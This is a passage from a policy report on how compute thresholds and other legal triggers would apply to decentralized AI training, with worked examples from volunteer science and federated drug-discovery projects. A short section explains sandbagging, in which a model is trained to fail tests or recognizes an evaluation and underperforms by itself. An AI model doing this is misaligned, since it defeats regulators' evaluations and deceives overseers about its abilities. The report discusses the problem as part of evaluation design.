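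The main drawback of a capability trigger is that it is hard to apply before training. A developer can estimate compute in advance but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and smaller models are an unreliable guide to what it will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

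If a company trains a model, testing it late can still be acceptable, because the company can keep the model on its own servers until the results are in. If 500 strangers train it together, each of them already has a full copy by then, and no regulator can recall the weights once they are public. The results can still show hospitals, laboratories or software companies what to prepare for.

A regulator could get earlier warning by joining a permissionless network with its own hardware and testing unfinished versions of the model. It might learn halfway through training that the model was becoming dangerous, but it would have no organizer to contact.

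A legal trigger based on capability also requires someone to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing would be effective only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

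### When a model scores below its ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. The same model may do much better with more time, access to software tools or a little extra training. A published model could score below the legal threshold when the regulator tests it and above it a week later, after someone else has fine-tuned it.

Underperformance can also be deliberate, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer has a reason to train its model to fail certain questions if doing so avoids legal duties. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and underperform even if no person intended it. A compute trigger avoids this problem because a model cannot change how many operations its training took.

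Regulators can reduce the gap by testing as a determined user would, with tools, plenty of time and some fine-tuning, and by setting the legal threshold below the level they fear. Open weights make this testing easier because testers can retrain the model without asking permission, whereas they depend on the company for that access to a closed model. Neither precaution guarantees that regulators will find everything, and a lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

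### Users, reach and access to tools

A deployment trigger imposes legal duties when a model reaches a certain number of users, or when someone connects it to sensitive systems such as bank accounts or industrial controls. The duties fall on whoever provides the service or makes the connection, usually a company with an address and a customer list.

Large services are also hard to hide. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that serving a popular model's users can eventually take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it. A developer could spread training over hundreds of sites, but a service with a hundred million customers would still be obvious.

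The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of deliberate misuse, since one person with one server can do harm. It also leaves out a company that uses a powerful model only internally. The users of the strangers' model can't be counted reliably. The hosting site records downloads, but one download might serve a single student or a company with a million customers, and people can pass on copies privately.

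A deployment trigger would cover a company that later builds a popular service on the model. The company could test the model and restrict its own customers' use of it, but it could not control anyone else's copy.

### The developer's revenue or spending

In 2025, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest AI developers as entities, rather than basing duties on each model's properties. This approach suits many of the duties lawmakers are considering. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which describe how an organization makes decisions about all its models. An entity rule would have covered OpenAI regardless of how much compute went into o1.

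A trigger based on a developer's revenue would work well against distributed training, because revenue is the same whether the company trains at one site or fifty. Companies also already calculate their revenue. The trigger can impose duties before a training run starts.

California's SB 53 uses a revenue test in addition to a compute threshold. Every developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional ones, such as publishing a safety framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers raised the revenue figure from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to answer the bill's opponents. A company with $10 billion in revenue therefore has no duties under the law if none of its models reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator still needs to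 know how much compute a developer used to tell whether the law applies.

A pure entity rule would need a test other than revenue, because revenue alone would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets. Spending on AI development is a better test, but it misses anyone who trains a capable model cheaply. At the prices in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the strangers' run would cost about $14 million, and no single entity would pay the whole amount. The strangers would have no duties under any size test that lawmakers have proposed.

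How a law uses the revenue test matters more for larger open runs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York use it only to decide which developers count as "large". A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, required more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. Under that draft, a volunteer network with no revenue would have had no duties even if it trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

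### Designation by an official

The EU AI Act already combines a fixed compute threshold with official judgment. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria the Commission must consider.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Could the Commission assess it for the strangers' model? |
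|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes, from the file |
| Quality or size of the training data | Only if participants published it |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | Roughly, if participants kept records |
| Types of input and output | Yes |
| Test results, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Yes, by running the model |
| Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No, because nobody registers |
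| Number of registered end-users | No |

The Commission could use this power on a distilled student that performs like its parent but took only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A fixed threshold alone would not cover that model. But a developer slightly below the threshold can't be sure whether the Commission will designate its model. The Commission also has to gather evidence, usually about a model that people are already using. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

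The evidence would be easy to collect for the strangers' model, but the Commission would still have no obvious provider to carry out the duties.

| Trigger | Would duties begin? | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | On paper | About 73 days into training | The provider, if there is one |
| Measured capability | If the score is high enough | When someone tests the model, probably after release | Whoever the law names, most likely the uploader |
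| Deployment | Not at first | When a later service grows large enough | The company running that service |
| Revenue or spending | No | Never | Nobody |
| Designation | Possibly | After an official review | The provider, if there is one |

Compute is the only trigger in the table that takes effect before the model is finished. A trigger based on developer size works best for companies like Google or OpenAI and does not work for decentralized training.

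### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a compute threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, then relying on tests and other evidence, not compute, to judge how dangerous they are. It also recommends a procedure for updating the threshold. Compute suits the first step because it can be estimated before there is a model to test.

The number of models strengthens the case for a filter. One evaluator who spent a day on each of the 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face would need 320 years to test them all, assuming 250 working days a year. A regulator therefore has to choose which models to test, and nearly all of the modified versions involved very little additional training.

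Ball's objections are weaker against a compute filter than against a compute threshold that alone decides which models are regulated. A filter can be somewhat wrong in either direction if officials can also designate models it misses. But hidden training remains a problem, because an unreported model never reaches the second stage. Distillation is also a problem, because the filter can miss a dangerous student model that used very little compute of its own.

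### The American bills of late 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law, were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- **The FRONTIER Act**, led by Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
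- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines compute with the developer's size, using revenue and spending figures for the previous 36 months.

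| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or initiated the training of, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report at release, report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework, register, hire an annual auditor |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

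The strangers' model is a fifth of the size needed to meet the bill's first test. If they trained one five times larger, the lightest duties might apply, but only to an "entity", which the bill does not define. The transparency report would also come late. The bill does not count sharing a model mainly to develop it as "deployment", so the report would be due only at release, when every participant already had the weights.

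Emergency powers would be a form of designation, but they too would apply only to models that have already passed the compute test. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violations could cost $10 million a day.

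The July text would also let officials raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan revised the bill in November, adding a category of risk from AI that can train its own successor.

Neither the July definitions nor Trahan's summary includes a special provision for training across sites, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in any of the three bills. This omission matters little for a single company under FRONTIER, which counts all the operations used for a model wherever they take place. But FRONTIER repeats California's wording, so it has the same gap when unrelated developers train a model in turn.

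SAFE comes closest to regulating capability directly. CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. If the input were compute, evaluators would again have to add it up across sites, though they would be working inside the company. A network of strangers has no central office where evaluators could work. There is still time to address this, because the sponsors were asking experts for comments on the text when they published their outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

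### Combining triggers

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define frontier models by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and would exempt startups and very small companies. This could require a developer to meet every condition or only one, and that choice matters more than the exact figures.

Suppose tests for compute, capability and developer size each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 5% of harmless ones, independently of one another. The results would be:

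- **All three required:** 0.8³ ≈ 51% of dangerous models and almost no harmless ones
- **Any one sufficient:** 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99% of dangerous models and 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of harmless ones

Real tests overlap because the richest companies also use the most compute, so the difference would be smaller. But 14% of 80,000 Llama variants is still about 11,000 models. Requiring all three conditions would instead cover too few models, because it would exempt any model without a rich developer, including the strangers' model, no matter how dangerous it is.

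A more sensible law would use each trigger for a different purpose. Compute or a designation would determine which models need testing, and the test result would determine which precautions each model needs. A developer's size would affect how much paperwork and outside auditing the developer has to pay for, but would not exempt it from testing. Large companies could have standing duties based on their spending, so a regulator wouldn't have to reconstruct each of their training runs.

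This would give officials a reason to test the weights of the strangers' model and publish the result. They could then require any company that builds a service on the model to take precautions before launch. The rule would still not cover people who run the model privately.

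## Effects on federated learning and volunteer science

Scientists pooled other people's computers long before anyone trained a large AI model that way. Volunteers lend home computers to research projects, and hospitals train shared models on scans they are not allowed to share with each other. In both cases, many machines with different owners work for weeks and periodically exchange data with the same server. A regulator would look for the same features in an undeclared training run.

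Rahman rates the burden of the recommended measures as low, but only for "parties not conducting distributed training". Hospitals that train a model together are conducting distributed training, so the ratings don't cover them.

### Folding@home

Folding@home has simulated the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers since 2000. It divides each simulation into independent work units. A volunteer's computer works on a unit for between tens of minutes and a few days, and contacts the project's servers only to download the unit and send back the result.

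When Folding@home turned to the COVID-19 virus in 2020, more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to its *2020 in review and happy new year 2021*. In under three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) estimated the peak at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. They assumed slow cards, which helps explain why Epoch AI's figure is more than twice as high. But they also counted the operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work. Counting the operations the cards themselves performed gives a lower total of about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ a second.

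The volunteers simulated a tenth of a second of protein motion, a huge amount for the field. The simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might attach to a protein.

### Ten drug companies and a shared model

In *federated learning*, several organizations train a shared model on data that stays with its owners, who send only model updates. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave. The companies used about 100 million measurements on 20 million compounds, plus two billion less precise ones. They treat this data as trade secrets.

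Each company had its own Amazon cloud account, and the AI company Owkin ran a central one. After every batch of data, each company sent a gradient to the central server, which added the ten gradients together and returned the total. The companies used the total to update the part of the model they shared, while each kept a final layer for its own laboratory tests. One pass through the data took 1.7 to 12.9 hours and was split into 50 or 80 batches. The companies therefore exchanged updates every two to ten minutes, compared with every 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1's nodes.

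The shared models closed about 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% in estimating the strength of the effect. The gains were small, but all ten companies planned to use the models. Others have since followed. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot in which five companies are trying the method on antibody drugs.

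### Chips "networked to perform workloads together"

MIRI's proposed treaty covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" if their combined capacity exceeds 15,840 trillion operations a second. Folding@home peaked at about 64 times that limit, or 33 times if measured in the cards' native operations. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating the project's raw total as AI capacity, because training is a very different kind of computation, but the treaty's limit applies to capacity regardless of what the chips compute.

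Whether the clause applies depends on what counts as an AI chip. The definition in MIRI's April post covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", but describes a networked cluster as "chips" rather than "AI chips". Read literally, that includes gaming cards and perhaps ordinary processors. The drafters probably meant something narrower, since Scher and colleagues call AI chips "expensive and specialized".

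Even the narrow reading could cover part of the project. NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral* describes software that lets companies and supercomputing centers donate spare time on their machines. If three universities each lent a server with eight H100s, the total of 24 would exceed the treaty's limit of 16, although each server alone would be at half the limit. The project's organizers could argue that independent work units are separate workloads, and the treaty is unclear on this point.

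If the clause did apply, Folding@home could not move its volunteers' machines into declared facilities. It would have to turn away data-center chips under the narrow reading of the clause, or nearly all its volunteers under the literal reading. It could also cross the limit quickly. Zimmerman and colleagues report that its computing power grew about 100-fold during the pandemic, which implies that it started at about two-thirds of the limit.

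MELLODDY rented servers with ordinary processors, so the narrow reading leaves it out. Hospitals are closer to being covered because they use graphics cards. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline brain tumors using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Forty-nine sites joined the training through a server at the University of Pennsylvania, and each needed a graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory. The treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes works out to about 26 gigabytes for each of the 49 sites. If every site bought a 32-gigabyte card and such cards counted, the group would need to register.

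### Cloud checks, classification, licenses and liability

| Measure | Folding@home | MELLODDY | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification | Applies only to the scientists' own cloud use | Applies, but Amazon already knows the companies | Cloud provider |
| Workload classification | Should come out as non-AI work | Comes out, correctly, as training | Provider flags, coordinator explains |
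| Chip licenses | Apply only to donated chips that have the feature | Do not apply to its servers | Chip owner |
| Operator liability | Does not apply, since it trains no AI model | Depends on how the law defines an operator | Owkin or the ten companies |

Customer identification would be the easiest of these to meet. MELLODDY spent $1.189 million on computing in its third year. Even if all of that had bought H100 time at the earlier price of $5 an hour, the chips would have performed

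(1.189 × 10⁶ ÷ 5) × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations

across 219 separate training runs, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ each. No threshold for large customers would come near that.

Classification is a harder problem, and a more accurate classifier would not solve it. Federated learning is training that exchanges data with outsiders, the pattern Seferis and Fist treat as suspicious. Checking only very large jobs would exclude MELLODDY, but a search for small nodes would always flag it. Chip measurements could probably distinguish Folding@home's simulations from training, but only the volunteers can take them. An internet provider would see encrypted traffic between thousands of homes and the same few servers.

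Licenses could hurt federated projects more than the networks they target. MELLODDY protected its updates with a method that required all ten companies to stay connected. If a successor used the same method on licensed chips, training would stop for everyone when one company's license lapsed. Covenant's run, by contrast, continued when participants dropped out. A university that lends chips to Folding@home would also use up some of its own license allowance.

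MELLODDY's models are unlikely to count as general-purpose under European law, because they predict chemical properties and don't generate text or images. A broader liability rule for whoever operates a training network would be harder to apply, because Owkin ran the server but could not see the updates, and each company ended up with a different model. A safe harbor of 10²¹ FLOP per contributor would protect the ten companies, but not necessarily Owkin.

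### Paperwork and lost participants

Federated projects already go through extensive checks. Before the tumor project could start, hospital security officers interviewed its organizers and reviewed the software. The organizers then tested every connection and answered many emails and calls. Pati and colleagues call this much coordination a "huge roadblock" unless better tools become available, but they did not count the hours. MELLODDY hired an outside security auditor, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code. Oldenhof and colleagues don't say what the audit cost.

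US government estimates give a rough idea of how much work new reporting duties would add. The Commerce Department's proposed reports on large clusters would have taken each company about 330 hours a year. If each of the 49 hospitals spent that long, the total would be around 16,000 hours, or a year's work for eight full-time employees. A single report from the University of Pennsylvania would take 330 hours. Both figures are probably too high, since the department had much larger clusters in mind. If a million Folding@home device owners each filed a form as short as an export notice for gaming cards, which takes 19 minutes, they would spend about 317,000 hours in total.

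If volunteers had to fill in a form, some would leave instead. Folding@home's work units are independent, so losing a tenth of its computers would reduce its output by roughly a tenth. A two-week wait for approval would have kept out all of the first 400,000 devices while the pandemic spread.

The tumor project offers some evidence that a federated model can lose participants with little loss of performance. Its final version used 6,314 patients from 71 sites, but it was not significantly better on patients from hospitals outside the training than a preliminary version that used 2,471 patients from 35 sites. However, that test had only 154 patients, and the hospitals that left because of paperwork would not be a random sample. Small ones without legal staff would probably leave first, and their scanners and patients may differ most from those of the big cancer centers. Losing hospitals would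 be a bigger problem for rarer diseases. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* notes that patients with rare cancers are few and widely scattered.

### Records that federated learning tries not to create

A model update can reveal what is in the training data even when the data itself is never shared. Oldenhof and colleagues cite tests in which someone with a single company's update could tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether that company had trained on a particular compound. MELLODDY therefore hid the individual updates.

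Suppose company A's update is 3 and company B's is 5. They secretly agree on a random number, 7, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 10 and −2, which add up to the correct total of 8 but don't reveal either update. MELLODDY's companies also added a second secret number so that the server could not read the total.

Records of who took part can undo some of this protection. If a compound's traces appear in the shared model just after a new company joins, the others can guess whose compound it is. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that companies join and leave only in groups. But a regulator adding up compute would want a log of each owner's operations, with dates and links to other sites.

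Such a log reveals far less than the updates do. It could not expose a compound unless somebody also had successive versions of the model. But it would show which competitors were cooperating and, since more data takes more computing, roughly how much data each had. In a hospital project, it could indicate how many patients with a rare disease each site treats. Folding@home takes measures to keep its volunteers anonymous, and a register would require their names.

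A regulator that needs only the total could avoid most of this. The companies could hide their operation counts the same way they hide their updates, so the regulator would learn the total but not any one company's count. However, a false count would be harder to trace.

### Exemptions and how people might abuse them

A rule could exempt models by purpose, such as science or medicine, and the EU AI Act already excludes models developed solely for scientific research and development. But a developer can call almost anything research, and in a federated project nobody outside a site can inspect its data to check. The model's design gives some evidence, since a network built to outline tumors in scans can't write text. A blanket exemption for medicine would also cover some of the models that worry governments most. Rahman notes that the revoked US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP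 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

An exemption for models with up to one billion parameters would cover the tumor project, because at about 14 bytes per parameter, a model that trains on an 11-gigabyte card has at most 0.8 billion. It would be difficult to abuse this exemption by training a small model for a very long time. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP with a billion parameters takes about 170 trillion tokens, and Rahman considers even tens of trillions of unique tokens more than anyone has assembled from the open web. A developer could more easily register the parts of a large model as separate small models, so the limit would have to apply to the assembled model.

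A rule could exempt projects that use little total compute. MIRI's treaty already allows training below 10²² FLOP without approval, and MELLODDY's average run was well under that. Extending this exemption to the cluster clause would free most federated projects from registration. At its peak, Folding@home performed 10²⁴ operations every 12 days, so it would qualify only if the rule ignored computing other than training. A developer could evade the rule by splitting one large run into a hundred small projects and merging the results, so the regulator would again have to trace each model's history.

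**By registered coordinator.** One organization could register the project and answer for it, so that volunteers and hospitals had no duties of their own. This would suit Folding@home, the University of Pennsylvania and Owkin, and it would need one report instead of 49 or a million. But participants usually run whatever the coordinator sends them, so a dishonest one could mix AI training into a science project. A regulator could lend the project some computers and examine the work they received. If 1% of the tasks were hidden training, checking 300 random tasks would find at least one with a probability of

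1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

provided the coordinator could not tell which computers belonged to the regulator.

Covenant AI could also register as a coordinator, so registration alone would exempt the sort of network the rules are meant for. Adding a limit on training compute would prevent this while still exempting the drug companies and the volunteers. Informal projects with no organization behind them would not qualify, including harmless ones run by a few students. If the compute limit were low enough, these projects could be exempted for staying under it, without having to register.

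## When to act, and how much burden is justified

Governments can reasonably ask hospitals, universities and volunteers to do some paperwork, but how much depends on how soon a decentralized training run could do serious harm. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralized training's effect on policy were overstated. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. A year later, Rahman concluded that the gap between what regulators can enforce and what developers could do was "actively growing".

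Epoch AI and Rahman are partly discussing different developers. Epoch AI asks how much computing open networks can attract, while Rahman asks what a rich developer could train in secret. Training in secret is worth the expense mainly under a ban.

### How fast the open runs are growing

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. At 20-fold a year, the time from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2026 to the EU's threshold is

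ln(10²⁵ ÷ (4.8 × 10²³)) ÷ ln 20 ≈ 1.01 years

The table also shows a slower growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant took eight times as much about 15 months later.

| Yearly growth | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's treaty) | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | June 2026 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
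| Fivefold | August 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Both dates in the first column have passed without a documented run larger than Covenant. The record grows in jumps, so one large run could bring it back to the trend, but the 20-fold rate looks doubtful as a forecast for the next year.

Some other evidence from 2026 gives more reason for optimism. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026), who founded a cryptocurrency investment firm and so has a stake in the claim, argues that the usual picture of a race between the United States and China overlooks a third competitor that is catching up. The technical evidence is better. *Agora* reports 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, even though machines joined its network 669 times and left it 607 times.

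### Why Epoch AI expects a slowdown

Epoch AI thinks the training methods could work at frontier scale, but doubts that the networks can collect enough chips this decade. The largest companies can afford more efficient data centers, so internet training will probably be left to small ones. Epoch AI estimates the networks' possible size from two precedents. Folding@home's peak sets the lower figure, 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and a network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment could reach 3 × 10²⁷. (Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so that comparison is only about money.)

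These ceilings are 50 to 5,000 times the size of the largest runs in late 2025. Epoch AI writes that growth could continue at its current rate for three to six years before reaching them. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold one takes 2.8, so either growth will slow or runs will reach the ceilings sooner than Epoch AI estimates.

Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide and separately estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But most of the remaining chips have owners with other uses for them, and a decentralized training network has to offer those owners something better than the income from renting them out.

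### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

If both of Epoch AI's growth rates held, decentralized runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, or mid-2031.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is much closer because it is fixed. About 2,900 H100s, less than 0.02% of the world's supply, could complete a run of that size in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. The run would use a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. Within a year or two, the European Commission may therefore have to decide who is responsible for an open network, long before any such network produces one of the world's most capable models.

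Raising the threshold would postpone the problem. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. That would delay the problem by about nine months if the compute used in decentralized runs grows 20-fold a year, and by 17 months if it grows fivefold.

Large companies already do distributed training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Policymakers therefore have no reason to wait for volunteer networks to grow before adopting rules that count one company's sites together.

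### The marginal-risk test

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad. They think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defenses.

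Covenant-72B adds very little risk by this test, because it only matches a model from 2023. A decentralized model that reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might not add much either, since anyone can already download Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took almost four times as much compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The decentralized model could still be more dangerous if it used better methods or more specialized data, so a regulator would have to test whether it gave anyone a new ability, which the compute figure alone wouldn't show.

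The answer would change if companies stopped publishing their best models, which Kryś and colleagues consider possible. Decentralized networks could then become the main source of powerful models that anyone can modify. Epoch AI concludes that governments cannot keep a model out of circulation by regulating big data centers if these networks can grow large enough to train it.

Comparing finished models also leaves out two risks. A peer-to-peer network that runs a model as well as training it may be impossible to shut down, even if the model is no better than others. A network can also start from a strong published model instead of training its own, as INTELLECT-2 did in 2025. It used more than 800 nodes to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest that the resulting model was slightly worse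 than the original, so the marginal risk was again small. Transformer's sources warn that decentralized training could become more important because of reinforcement learning, which a count of new pretraining compute would miss.

The potential benefits of decentralized training are a reason to limit the burden of regulation. Kryś and colleagues hope that it could use data that owners won't give to an AI company, such as private conversations and readings from cars, without moving the data across borders. The resulting models might suit local needs better than one from a large American company. Like the networks' developers, they also hope it will provide a counterweight to the largest companies. No open network has yet delivered these benefits at scale, but heavy rules now could prevent any from trying.

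### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures on how well they would work if governments adopted them and how much they would burden people who don't do distributed training.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
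| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, not measurements, and two of the "high" ones depend on the size of the hidden run.

**Chip registry.** A registry with gaps might still stop a hidden run that needs 75,000 chips. But Rahman's run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 540. To keep a developer from getting that many unregistered chips, the registry would have to miss fewer than one in 29,000 of the world's 15.7 million. A rating of "high" seems too generous against that run.

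**Rewards for informants.** Assume again that one person at each site knows about the run. For a 90% chance of at least one report, each of them must have this chance of reporting:

- 68% at the 2 sites of the 10²⁴ run
- 6.5% at the 34 sites of the 10²⁵ run
- 0.05% at the 4,706 sites of the 10²⁶ run

"High" is convincing for the largest run and plausible for the middle one if the reward is generous. It is wrong for the smallest.

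The ratings also leave out how long each measure takes to introduce.

### Lead time, reversibility and cost

A government unsure whether a threat will arrive should prefer measures that are quick to introduce, easy to withdraw, and tolerable even if they prove unnecessary. The table lists the main responses roughly in order of how well they meet these criteria.

| Response | Time to take effect | Can a government undo it? | Cost if the threat never comes |
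|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a compute figure with each model | Months | Easily | A few lines per release |
| Rewards for informants | Months after a law passes | Easily | A small office with few cases |
| Shared reports from cloud companies | Probably years, since companies need common identifiers and a central body | Yes, but the records remain | Identity checks on large customers |
| Register of very large clusters | Months | Yes, but the list remains | Paperwork for a few companies |
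| Register of clusters above 16 H100s | Months on paper, far longer to find small owners | Partly, since owners may have moved their machines | Inspections and moves for universities and small firms |
| Location checks on new chips | A year or more after a law passes | Mostly, if they are only software | Some loss of foreign buyers' trust |
| Licensing or metering built into chips | Five and a half to eight years | Poorly, since the chips stay in use | New designs, lost sales and an off-switch that criminals could attack |

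The first two are easy to justify now. Suppose an informant office costs $5 million a year and has nothing to do for five years. The $25 million would still be well spent if there were a 1% chance that going without the office would lead to $2.5 billion of damage. The delay is mostly political. The Senate's bill on chip smuggling, introduced in April 2025, still isn't law. Kryś and colleagues complained in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was already too slow.

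The decision on chip licensing is harder. If governments wait for a dangerous run before starting, the technology will arrive years too late. But even if manufacturers started today, the technology would not be widespread until after the last date in the growth table, so it can't address the first run above the EU's or California's threshold, though it might help with later ones.

Ansari gives another reason to start early. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, so governments can currently require a new feature by dealing with very few companies. That may not last as China builds its own industry. But moving too aggressively could shorten this period. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chipmaking.

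A sensible compromise is to fund the research now and decide later whether to require the feature. Research places no duty on chip owners. A government that later decided against licensing would have lost the research money but would not have put an off-switch in every data center.

### Rules that wait for an event

A legislature can also pass a law now whose heavier duties begin only after a stated event. For decentralized training, the stages might be:

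| Event | What would begin |
|---|---|
| A public run passes 10²⁴ FLOP | A government institute tests the model and publishes the results |
| A public run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Coordinators of large runs register, and cloud companies share reports |
| A decentralized model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has | Coordinators need approval before training anything larger |
| Investigators confirm a hidden run above a legal threshold | Smaller clusters must register, and inspections increase |

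The third stage applies the marginal-risk test directly. The fourth stage is included because the secret developer in Rahman's simulation would never appear in a count of public runs.

Monitoring public runs would be cheap because Epoch AI already keeps a database of over 100 papers on decentralized training, and *Agora* has a public dashboard. An official body such as the EU's AI Office should confirm each figure, since a private research group shouldn't be able to trigger legal duties by revising its data.

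The trigger must count completed operations, because announcements and model sizes are poor guides to the compute used. In April, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter run on Covenant's old subnet. By August the subnet had produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model a hundredth of that size. A 110-billion-parameter successor was also online, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reports that its parameters were still random numbers. The successor is designed to use only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a trillion tokens would take 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant's total.

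A trigger can also come too late. If preparing a measure takes 18 months, the alarm has to go off 18 months before a run crosses the threshold that matters. For the EU's threshold, the alarm should be set at:

- **Fivefold yearly growth:** 10²⁵ ÷ 5^1.5 ≈ 9 × 10²³ FLOP
- **20-fold yearly growth:** 10²⁵ ÷ 20^1.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Covenant-72B is large enough that governments should already be preparing if the faster trend holds. If the slower trend holds, they can wait for a run about twice as large. Since preparation is a small burden compared with enforcement, it makes sense to time preparation by the faster trend and to start legal duties only when the threshold is actually crossed.

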